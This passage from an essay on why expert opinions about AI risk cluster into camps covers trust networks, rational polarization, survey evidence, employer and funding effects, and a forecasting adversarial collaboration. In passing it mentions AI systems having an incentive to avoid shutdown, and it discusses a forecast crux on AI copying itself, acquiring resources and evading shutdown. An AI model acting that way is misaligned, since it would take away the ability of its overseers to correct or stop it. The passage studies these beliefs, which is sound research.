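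Nobody in the model is biased in the usual sense. The doctors want the truth, report honestly, feel no pressure to conform and have no ideology that links migraine to asthma. They judge a colleague's reliability by whether that colleague has reached what look like the right conclusions, which seems sensible but harms the group. Doctors who wrongly prefer an old pill stop listening to those who prescribe the new one, who are their only source of evidence about it. As mistrust rises, the share of doctors with false beliefs in a split group approaches half.

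This weakens Joshi's premise that no plausible psychology would lead people to the wrong answer on one unrelated subject after another. People who stop listening to the colleagues with the best evidence could be wrong about many unrelated subjects without being generally bad at reasoning.

The model shows that factions can form this way, but not that the AI camps did. Weatherall and O'Connor say that real factions may also have common causes. They point out that if people trusted anyone who agreed with them on at least one question, having more questions to discuss could bring them together instead. Some mistrust is useful when other people are trying to mislead you, which never happens in the model.

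In a version of the model where the group starts out split on the first question, chance decides which side ends up with which answer to the second. If trust alone produced the AI packages, we should therefore sometimes find communities with the usual package reversed, such as one that expects AGI late and thinks alignment is nearly hopeless. Supporters of acceleration do combine short timelines with confidence about alignment, so the usual pairing isn't universal. But the AI debate has happened only once, so it offers limited evidence, like a single run of the simulation.

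### How reasonable people can drift apart

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst describes another way people can polarize without being irrational. He discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between graduate school at Oxford and at Harvard. Cohen had no opinion on whether some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Most Oxford students thought so and most Harvard students didn't, so he could predict which view he would come to hold at each place, even though his choice of university was no evidence about who was right.

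A graduate choosing between an AI safety fellowship and an ordinary machine-learning lab could probably make a similar prediction about their future p(doom). Dorst argues that people whose views change predictably may be responding reasonably to evidence that is clearer in one direction than in the other, rather than just absorbing the opinions around them.

The example is a puzzle in which you decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you know the answer, but if you don't, you can't tell whether none exists or you missed it.

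Suppose half of 100 puzzles have a solution, and you find half of the solutions. You are now certain that those 25 puzzles have one. Of the other 75, 25 also have a solution, so if you knew exactly how good you were at these puzzles, your confidence that each one has a solution would drop to 33%. Your average confidence over all 100 would stay at 50%. But if you aren't sure how much your failure to find a solution tells you, you might only drop to 45%. Your average confidence then rises to about 59%, although only 50% of the puzzles have solutions.

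Looking for words still made your probabilities more accurate, reducing their average squared error from 0.25 to 0.18. Dorst proves that a long series of such steps, each of which a person can reasonably expect to improve their accuracy, can produce a large, predictable shift in opinion.

Looking for flaws in an argument is similar. A pessimist who examines the claim that countermeasures will keep up with AI may find a definite mistake, but if they don't, they may have missed one. The same is true of an optimist who examines the claim that AI will escape human control. If each mostly examines the other side's arguments, both will tend to grow more confident, without ignoring anything they found.

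People can also come to disagree because they notice different things. In a hypothetical example, half of all reports about new AI systems describe a safety failure and, independently, half describe a useful new ability. A worried reader always notices a failure, but when there isn't one, thinks only about whether the system is useful and doesn't register that nothing went wrong. This reader is certain of a failure in half of the reports and still assumes a 50% chance of one in each of the others, and so estimates that 75% of reports describe failures. An enthusiast with the opposite habit would overestimate useful abilities by the same amount.

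Both kinds of drift depend on people not correcting for their own habits. A reader who kept a tally of reports without failures would soon notice the problem. Dorst may be right that the drift is often reasonable, but that doesn't show that people's conclusions are right. If we could have predicted someone's view from the community they joined, their agreement adds little to the case for it.

### The summit and its reading list

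The February 2026 summit on existential risk led to a dispute about several of these mechanisms at once. Around the time of the survey, attendees shared memos they had written about what the field should do. One critic described how a summit could manufacture agreement. The organizers invite people partly because they share a set of ideas, have them read memos by some of the group's most central people, survey them, and then present the results as what the field's leaders think. The critic was mainly concerned about takeovers by humans using AI, the problem that attendees most wanted to give more resources to and that several widely read memos had promoted as a priority.

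The organizers agreed that they had selected for concern about existential risk, which they considered fair for an event on that subject. They accepted that some talks and popular memos emphasized human takeovers, and that some people had read those memos before answering the survey. But they had highlighted particular memos only at first and soon ranked them by attendees' votes, in which some of the highlighted memos did worse than others. They thought many attendees had probably answered before reading any memos, though they didn't have full data.

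The votes don't settle the dispute, because people might vote for a memo that persuaded them or for one they already agreed with. The organizers could learn more by comparing attendees who answered the survey before the memos appeared with those who answered later. With about 30 people in each group, though, a difference of less than roughly half a point on the five-point scale would probably be hard to distinguish from chance. Early respondents may also differ from late ones in ways unrelated to the memos.

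If the invitations skewed the results, the survey accurately describes the attendees but not the wider field. If the memos did, it may not even describe what the attendees thought a month earlier.

### Deference and mistaken ideas about colleagues

The best direct evidence of deference is old and comes from a small group. In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular in AI safety said whose views on AI timelines they relied on most. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. The survey grouped Cotra with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky because their views seemed to rest on similar assumptions. Someone who relied on all three would therefore have had fewer than three independent sources.

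Respondents may also have chosen "Myself" too often, since people like to think they make up their own minds. In a discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one reader pointed out that people can think a technical argument has convinced them when they are really trusting whoever made it. Sam Clarke, who helped run the deference survey, admitted to often doing this.

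To conform, people need some idea of what their colleagues believe, and that idea can be wrong. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on their own views and their guesses about the community's. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly believed the community saw alignment research as incompatible with making AI more capable. They did guess accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising.

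Although the forecasts are now old, the mismatch is still informative because a researcher who wanted to fit in would have moved towards shorter timelines than most colleagues really had. The survey doesn't show that anyone did this, and if everyone had, there would have been no gap between their own views and their guesses about the community's views. The mismatch may have arisen because people with short timelines talked and wrote more. Repeating the questions with the same people would show whether their views move towards what they think the community believes.

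### An audience before and after a talk

The 2026 Harvard survey, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, is more useful for studying influence because it asked the same people twice. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with a physicist who raised objections, and then took questions. Among the 89 people whose before and after answers the researchers could match, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 people (61%) didn't change their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

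The increase was largest among the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show much.

Sorting probably explains most of the audience's worry, though it can't explain why the same people gave higher answers an hour later. The audience arrived with an average estimate about 34 percentage points above the 16% that AI researchers gave in 2023, and the event added only about 6 points. The comparison with researchers is rough, because the Harvard question assumed "unimpeded" development and was asked more than two years later. Those who had read a lot about the subject were no more worried on arrival than those who had read little.

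The survey can't show why people changed their answers. They may have found the arguments convincing, trusted the speaker or felt that a higher answer was expected, although the polling was anonymous. There was no comparison group that heard a skeptic. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they might have been less impressed. Soares also co-wrote the study. The survey asked about risk but not about timelines or takeoff, so it can't show whether people persuaded about risk that evening also changed the other views in the package.

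### Which communities researchers have studied

The most detailed study of how an AI camp forms its beliefs, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), is about the pessimists. It examines online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one community whose social life and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, find the forums through it, and then choose a job based on what people there say about AI. The student would meet arguments about timelines, alignment and what to do about them in the same places, which could bundle the beliefs even without any pressure to agree.

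*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on that study to warn of a "monoculture" that relies heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that researchers document their work well enough for outsiders to check and challenge it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives examples of how trust works among AI safety researchers. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, people must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. One researcher who was hiring said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These habits save time, which matters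 to people who expect AGI soon, but they also make outsiders less likely to spot a mistake that everyone inside shares.

There is some comparable evidence about people who put present harms first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed co-authorship at 12 conferences and found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, while 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. By this measure, the two communities are about equally closed.

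Both figures probably exaggerate the separation. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, so co-authors will often get the same label because of a paper they share. About half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields. Co-authors who study the same subject may also hold different beliefs about it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that hostile exchanges between the fields can crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views. If those people stay quiet, each side's views will look more uniform than they are. But they studied papers, and they say the communities themselves still need sociological research.

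Comparable studies of skeptics and supporters of acceleration are hard to find. The study by Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out other communities. It appeared in a journal issue that also criticized the AI industry's power over what computer scientists can say, according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Critics of AI safety therefore helped decide which community was studied. There are a few signs of pressure toward optimism. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

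Researchers have therefore looked more closely at the pessimists' social lives than at the optimists'. The evidence shows that AI safety is a close-knit field, but it doesn't show that the field is more close-knit than its rivals. To find out, researchers would have to ask investors, start-up founders and academic skeptics about whose judgement they trust and which opinions about AI they would hesitate to share with colleagues.

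## Employer, discipline and funding

Knowing someone's broad profession hardly helps us guess their views on AI, though it should if jobs shape opinions strongly. Jobs are another possible explanation for these views because people at AI companies often own shares whose value depends on the technology, and many safety researchers live on grants from funders who fear it.

### Broad professions predict little

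Murphy and colleagues compared four groups of LEAP's experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. They compared each of the six possible pairs of groups on 68 forecasts, making 408 comparisons. They found statistically significant differences in 32 of them (7.8%), while chance alone should produce about 20. But 32 isn't clearly more than chance, because the 68 forecasts came from 14 questions, and a chance difference on one forecast tends to recur on others from the same question.

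Comparisons between groups of this size can't rule out a difference on any single question. If two groups of 76 differed by 0.3 standard deviations, a comparison would detect it less than half the time. But if differences that large were common, nearly half of the comparisons would have been significant. The typical difference is probably closer to a tenth of a standard deviation, in which case group membership would explain well under 1% of the variation in forecasts between two groups. The same tests did find that LEAP's 60 superforecasters differed significantly from its experts on about 30% of the forecasts, usually because the superforecasters expected less progress.

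Karger and colleagues also found much more disagreement within groups than between them. Economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public each had a median forecast of 2.5% for annual US economic growth. But growth may be unusually easy to agree on, because most people stay close to the historical figures.

Both surveys were mainly about progress and its economic effects. A team at University College London instead asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and that the share was about the same in academia and industry. Another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

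A person's biggest worry isn't the same as their p(doom). Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might still name misinformation as their biggest worry because it is already happening. Karanam also sorted most of the answers by hand and split related worries among several categories. Adding the categories for advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety fears would bring the total to at most 12%. But these measurement problems affect both sectors, so they probably don't hide a large gap between academia and industry.

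Older evidence is consistent with this. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (2022), Gates analyzed interviews with 97 AI researchers from early 2022. Gates had presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to accept both, and industry researchers leaned only weakly towards shorter timelines. Gates also looked at AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which people in industry were more worried than academics, the opposite of what we would expect if company salaries made people complacent.

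### Jobs that do predict views

Safety researchers are the clearest exception, as their much greater concern about catastrophe in Field's survey showed.

Views on AI risk can vary with employer even within AI safety. In 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term AI questions estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems failed to do what people intended. The five who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 80%, compared with 28% among the others who named an employer. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the MIRI group is tiny and a MIRI employee ran the survey, which may have affected who replied.

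Specialists in AI risk also seem to see more danger than AI experts in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of these specialists in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, letting them read each other's reasons between rounds. On average, the specialists estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody adopts new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

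LEAP's ninth wave included a question about an event that could be much smaller, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a one in four chance that it would come by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031. The comparison is rough, because Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as damage to democracy, and reported means instead of medians. Only nine of their specialists worked at frontier AI companies, so the study is weak evidence of whether company staff agree.

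The heads of AI companies tend to have shorter timelines than other experts. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during President Trump's second term. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years. The shorter timelines may not be hype, since Todd's comparison suggests that company leaders have forecast recent progress better than most outsiders.

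Professional standing may matter too. In Gates's interviews, researchers who accepted both risk arguments tended to be at higher-ranked universities. The correlation was 0.37 among 67 people, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.56. Those who rejected the arguments had fewer widely cited papers on average. Gates tested many pairs of variables without correcting for multiple comparisons. Senior researchers were also more likely to have heard of AI safety, and researchers who had heard of it were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments.

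### Why both findings can be true

LEAP's professional groups are broad enough to hide large differences between employers. Only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected faster progress than the other 56 by one standard deviation, the industry average would rise by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. People at the top AI companies were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the experts LEAP invited but 8% of those who responded.

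The policy group includes people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, and from the AI Now Institute, which is more concerned about the power of the companies building AI. If their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the average, they cancel out and the policy group looks typical. A person's employer could then be a good predictor of their views even though working in policy is not.

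Some jobs also attract people who already hold a particular view of AI risk. Few people become safety researchers if they think AI is already safe, whereas an economist can study AI while believing almost anything about its dangers.

Differences between groups also depend on the subject of the question. Safety researchers stand out for their views on catastrophe, but LEAP's comparison of professions used its first three waves, which asked about topics such as mathematics benchmarks, driverless cars and drug discovery. The ninth wave asked about catastrophe, although its published summary combines all the experts. A breakdown by profession would show whether people who agree about the pace of AI disagree about its dangers depending on where they work.

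### What each job rewards

| Reward | Answers it favors | Answers it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and shares at an AI company | AI will be powerful soon, and developers can control it | Progress is stalling, or the company should stop |
| Grants from funders worried about catastrophe | AI could come soon, and alignment is hard | The risk is negligible |
| Academic standing | Claims that colleagues can check | Bold forecasts about events with no precedent |
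| Consulting | AI will have large effects that clients can prepare for | The effects are decades away, or beyond anyone's control |
| Books and media appearances | Confident predictions in either direction | Mixed or uncertain views |

These pressures are plausible, but their effects haven't been measured. They could help explain packages because most of them favor particular combinations of answers. Company shares and safety grants both give people a financial reason to expect AGI soon, but they favor opposite answers about alignment. If money were driving opinion, company staff and grant-funded researchers should agree about when AGI will arrive and disagree about whether it can be controlled. Academics who depend on neither source of money should expect AGI later than both groups. None of the surveys described so far reports the figures needed to check this.

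The Economist suggested, in an article quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), that people may make grand claims about AI with marketing in mind. This could apply to warnings as well as promises, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. But marketing is unlikely to be the main reason timelines have become shorter. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* covers forecasts from five groups of experts, all of which had shortened their estimates in recent years. The groups outside the AI companies may have been influenced by the companies' views, however, and 80,000 Hours has a stake in the matter because it encourages people to choose careers in AI safety.

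Academic incentives might explain Gates's result about university rankings. In 2022, fear of advanced AI was an unusual view among researchers, and a famous professor could hold it with little risk to their career. Or the researchers at the best universities may have been better at judging the arguments. We can't tell from the interviews which explanation is right.

### Who paid for the surveys

Much of the evidence about what experts believe comes from surveys paid for by people with their own views. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, funded the survey by Karger and colleagues. It also funded LEAP, together with Craig Falls. ERA, a fellowship program for research on AI risk, funded Field's survey. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study by Saeri and colleagues and reviewed its design, but the researchers say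 the bank didn't influence the data or the analysis.

The results don't suggest that Open Philanthropy bought the answers it wanted. LEAP's experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did, and economists expected even rapid AI progress to add only modestly to growth. Funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers ask and who agrees to answer them.

LEAP shows some sign of the second effect. Ties to effective altruism were more common among its respondents (28%) than among the people it invited (14%). Murphy and colleagues defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer had received money from the movement or whose work focused on AI safety. When they reduced this group's weight to about 12%, the overall results barely changed.

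This is less reassuring than it sounds, because reducing a group's share from 28% to 12% changes the average by only 16% of the gap between that group and everyone else. If people with ties to effective altruism gave an outcome a 35% chance and the others gave it 20%, the average would fall from 24.2% to 21.8%. Publishing separate forecasts for the two groups would show whether there is such a gap.

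Surveys from outside this network need the same scrutiny. Karanam's team works at a center for responsible innovation, and she presents the low figure for existential risk as a correction to media hype.

### Staff who ask for limits on their own industry

Some AI company employees have asked for limits on AI development despite their financial interest in it, which suggests that salaries don't determine people's views. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Leo Gao of OpenAI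 added a personal comment describing a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

The signatories asked for the means to slow down, writing that society "may need the option to buy time". The statement does not commit any company to using that option. Some of the coverage implied a stronger request: ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented it as a demand to slow down.

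A skeptic could also object that the statement serves the companies' interests, since limits on everyone would restrain their rivals and might protect whoever is ahead, and a public warning advertises how powerful their products are. The signatories say each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A person who sincerely feared losing control of AI would therefore ask for common rules, but so would an executive who wanted protection from competitors.

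A signature is stronger evidence of a person's views when they risk more by signing. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so a junior employee at one of these companies was hardly defying management by signing. Suppose that without such support, 50% of employees who fear losing control of AI would sign, along with 5% of those who don't. If the two groups are the same size, a signer has a 91% chance of being worried. If support from the top raises those figures to 60% and 30%, the chance falls to 67%.

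A request that would burden the signatories' own companies would be stronger evidence. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closer to making such a request when he suggested in a comment that companies start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

The statement is still evidence against the idea that working for an AI company makes people see little danger. Its signatories endorse much of the worried package: AI research may soon accelerate sharply, control may fail, and governments aren't ready. But we can't tell from the statement how common this package is among company staff, because we don't know how many people saw it and chose not to sign.

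### Selection or influence

When people in a particular job tend to share a view, the job may have changed their minds, or people with that view may have been more likely to take the job. One way to separate these explanations is to ask people about their views before and after they change jobs, and compare them with people who don't change jobs.

Suppose a group of university researchers give their p(doom) now and again in two years. The average falls from 8% to 6% among those who join AI companies in between, and rises from 12% to 14% among those who stay. Half of the final 8-point gap existed before anyone changed jobs, so it reflects selection. The other half appeared afterwards, as the two groups' views moved in opposite directions.

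Even that second half might not be due to pay, because people inside a company see unreleased models and learn how well its safety work is going. Following people who later leave would help show the cause. If their views return to what they were before they joined, money or colleagues' opinions were probably responsible. If not, they may have learned something. For grants, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups probably started out with similar views.

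As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a survey that tracks views on AI risk across job changes. LEAP comes closest, because it records people's affiliations when they enroll and can survey them again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 panelists twice about AI's impact. If a tenth of them had changed employers in between, that would be about 26 people. Their answers would have to move over a third of a point more than everyone else's for the difference to be statistically significant, and the experts' average moved less than that.

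A larger study should be possible, because people seem willing to answer again. Gates emailed 86 of the interviewed researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the interview, which took an hour at most, had a lasting effect on their beliefs. If a single conversation can do that, several years among colleagues who share a view could plausibly have a much larger effect.

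## Is there one underlying disposition?

Apart from outside influences such as communities and employers, the packages could come from a latent disposition, a single trait or habit of thought that shapes many beliefs. Someone who expects the world to change abruptly, for example, might give short timelines, a fast takeoff and a high p(doom) for that reason alone. The answers would then correlate because they share a cause, even if none of them influenced the others.

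### Testing for a single factor

A one-factor model treats each answer as a mixture of a shared trait and something specific to the question. An answer's loading is its correlation with the trait. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between any two answers is the product of their loadings.

Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for short timelines, 0.6 for fast takeoff, 0.5 for hard alignment and 0.4 for distrust of institutions. Timelines and takeoff should then correlate at 0.48, and alignment and institutions at 0.20. The product of those two correlations is 0.096. The other two ways of pairing the four questions give 0.40 × 0.24 and 0.32 × 0.30, which also equal 0.096. Researchers can check whether these three products match in survey data without observing the trait directly. If the products differ by more than chance allows, one factor isn't enough to explain the correlations.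 The test needs at least four questions, because with three the model has as many loadings as there are correlations and can usually fit them perfectly.

A good fit doesn't show what the factor is. A belief about how far AI can exceed human ability could produce the same pattern, and so could belonging to one of two camps. There might not even be a common cause. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated considerations, and each answer depends on a random selection of them: 64 for timelines, 36 for takeoff, 25 for alignment and 16 for institutions. Timelines and takeoff will share about 23 considerations, so their correlation will be 23/√(64 × 36), or 0.48. The other correlations will also match those in the one-factor model. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to the idea of general intelligence in 1916.

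To identify the factor, researchers would have to measure a candidate trait separately, preferably with questions unrelated to AI. If views on timelines and alignment correlate at 0.36, a trait that correlates at 0.6 with each could account for the whole correlation. A trait that correlates at 0.3 with each would account for only 0.09, a quarter of it. Even the basic test for a single factor can't be run yet, because it requires correlations among all four cruxes.

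### The main candidates

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, distinguishes two approaches to AI safety in *More Is Different for AI*. The Engineering approach starts from problems that AI systems already have, or minor problems that will probably get worse. The Philosophy approach starts by thinking about very advanced AI. A person's approach could affect their views on several cruxes at once, since nobody has yet seen a fast takeoff or a superintelligence escaping control.

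But people can have good reasons to change their approach. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* argues that AI often changes in kind when it grows in scale. For example, people had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became the dominant way to build AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. An engineer who finds this history convincing has a reason to think more like a philosopher.

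A proposal from the worried side of the debate lists four differences in mindset that might explain why many machine-learning researchers seem calm about the risk:

- Some people make cautious-sounding predictions, while others make cautious decisions.
- Some wait for a clear alarm, while others want to act before there is one.
- Some assume that advanced AI will resemble the AI they know, while others allow for something new.
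- Some think of extinction as an abstraction, while others picture it as concretely as a death in the family.

Yudkowsky illustrates the first difference with a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that the bridge will get half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes that it will get ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. The first two differences are largely about when to act, so they explain why people with the same p(doom) want different policies better than they explain why forecasts correlate. The list is also based on the assumption that the calm researchers are the ones making a mistake, but a skeptic could write a similar list about people who mistake a vivid story for evidence.

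Another candidate is what people expect to happen by default. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) quotes a participant who contrasted "default-success" with "default-failure" reasoning. Suppose a skeptic thinks extinction requires four independent things to go wrong, and gives each a 50% chance. The skeptic will put the risk at about 6%. A worried person who thinks survival requires four independent things to go right, with the same odds for each, will put it at about 94%.

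Field's contrast between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent could also be the common factor. But whether AI will have goals of its own is already part of the dispute about alignment, so this difference looks more like a shared belief than a trait.

General optimism fits the usual package poorly. Someone who is optimistic about technology should expect advanced AI soon and expect it to be safe, as supporters of acceleration do. General pessimism could explain high estimates of risk, but not why worried people are so impressed by AI's abilities. Pessimism may still play a part. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters about existential threats, especially AI.

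| Candidate | What it predicts about AI | What it predicts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in abstract arguments | Fast takeoff and hard alignment, but no particular date | Concern about other dangers nobody has yet seen |
| Expecting abrupt change | Early AI, fast takeoff and large effects, good or bad | High probabilities for dramatic events of all kinds |
| Seeing AI as an agent | Hard alignment, but no particular date | Nothing in particular |
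| General pessimism | High risk and weak institutions | High estimates of the risk from war and pandemics |
| Political loyalty | Answers that follow a party's position | Similar divisions over other technologies |

### Personality, politics and the public

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the skeptics in their study may have been more conscientious than the people concerned about AI. The skeptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and communicated well by email. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These are impressions about 22 participants, not results from a personality test. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who are likely to be patient with forecasting questions whatever they think about AI.

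Rosenberg and colleagues asked about politics only by having participants forecast whether supporters of one major American party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority by 2030. Both groups of participants gave a median probability of 20%, and the typical member of each said the answer wouldn't change their estimate of the risk. This doesn't show whether participants' own politics had influenced their views.

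Evidence about the public wouldn't settle whether one disposition underlies experts' views. A person who has never thought about takeoff may answer every question from a general feeling about technology or party loyalty. A single factor could therefore fit the public's answers well but experts' answers badly, because experts have more specific reasons for each answer.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

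The fullest test of what explains the disagreement is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, which Rosenberg and colleagues describe in their report. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

For the skeptical group, the researchers chose people who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, they looked for AI safety researchers and other well-informed people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

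The definition of existential catastrophe was narrow, covering extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously.

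Rosenberg and colleagues compared four explanations for the gap: the groups didn't understand each other, disagreed about what would happen by 2030, disagreed about what would happen in the longer run, or had different worldviews.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics left out an important argument when they summarized the other side. This was the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

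The lack of agreement at the end isn't unusual either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects said they or their opponents had changed their minds, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What the groups expected by 2030

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. For each one chosen, participants estimated how likely the event was and how it would change their estimate of existential risk.

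The best crux for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar organization would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the pair of participants with the median result, the skeptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. They would be about 30 percentage points apart if METR found these abilities and 19 points apart if it didn't. Their combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR will find them. On average, the two would end up just under 22 points apart, which reduces their disagreement by only about one point, or 5%.

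Nearly all of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that METR doesn't find these abilities, which would reassure the concerned group. If METR did find them, the median skeptic would put the risk at 1%, while the median concerned participant would still put it at 25%.

The groups agreed about some near-term events. The concerned group gave a milestone in AI coding a 65% chance, and the skeptics gave it 70%. The skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems, giving this a 20% chance compared with the concerned group's 10%. But the skeptics gave the METR finding a 1% chance, while the concerned group gave it 25%.

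Across the full set of forecasts, the skeptics' answers look more like a tendency to expect the world to stay as it is than like simple optimism. Their median was lower than the concerned group's on 30 of the 37 questions, equal on three and higher on four. Optimists should have given low probabilities to bad events and high ones to reassuring events. The skeptics did think a long war between major powers was less likely (2% against 11.5%), but they also gave lower probabilities to an enforced six-month pause in AI development (3% against 5%) and to a US requirement to test AI before release (10% against 80%).

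This evidence is only suggestive, because the questions overlap and are mostly about dramatic changes. Superforecasters may also have learned from experience that predictions of dramatic change are usually wrong. The testing question doesn't fit the familiar package, in which people worried about AI expect governments to do little. But on a longer question about AI regulation, the skeptics gave the higher probability, 50% against 36%.

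Of the questions about the years to 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median skeptic's wouldn't change. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Some of what looks like a difference in temperament could therefore come from each group trusting only like-minded people.

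### Agreement over a thousand years

The disagreement was much smaller when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI making people's lives much worse.

| Period | Concerned group, median | Skeptics, median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
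| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians. Before 2100, the concerned group's estimate for this wider set of outcomes was less than five times the skeptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe. Over the whole thousand years, the groups nearly agreed.

This is further evidence against general optimism, because an optimist would hardly give disaster a 30% chance. The skeptics mainly expected everything to take longer. The median skeptic still thought AI would probably outperform people at most cognitive work by 2100, but some expected a long list of remaining tasks, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by then but not be widely used, compared with 4% among the concerned.

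### Why the researchers point to worldviews

After eight weeks of discussion and 37 forecasts about possible cruxes, most of the disagreement remained. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that some of it came from differences that go beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The skeptics found it extraordinary that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary that people would survive alongside something more intelligent, since the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals.

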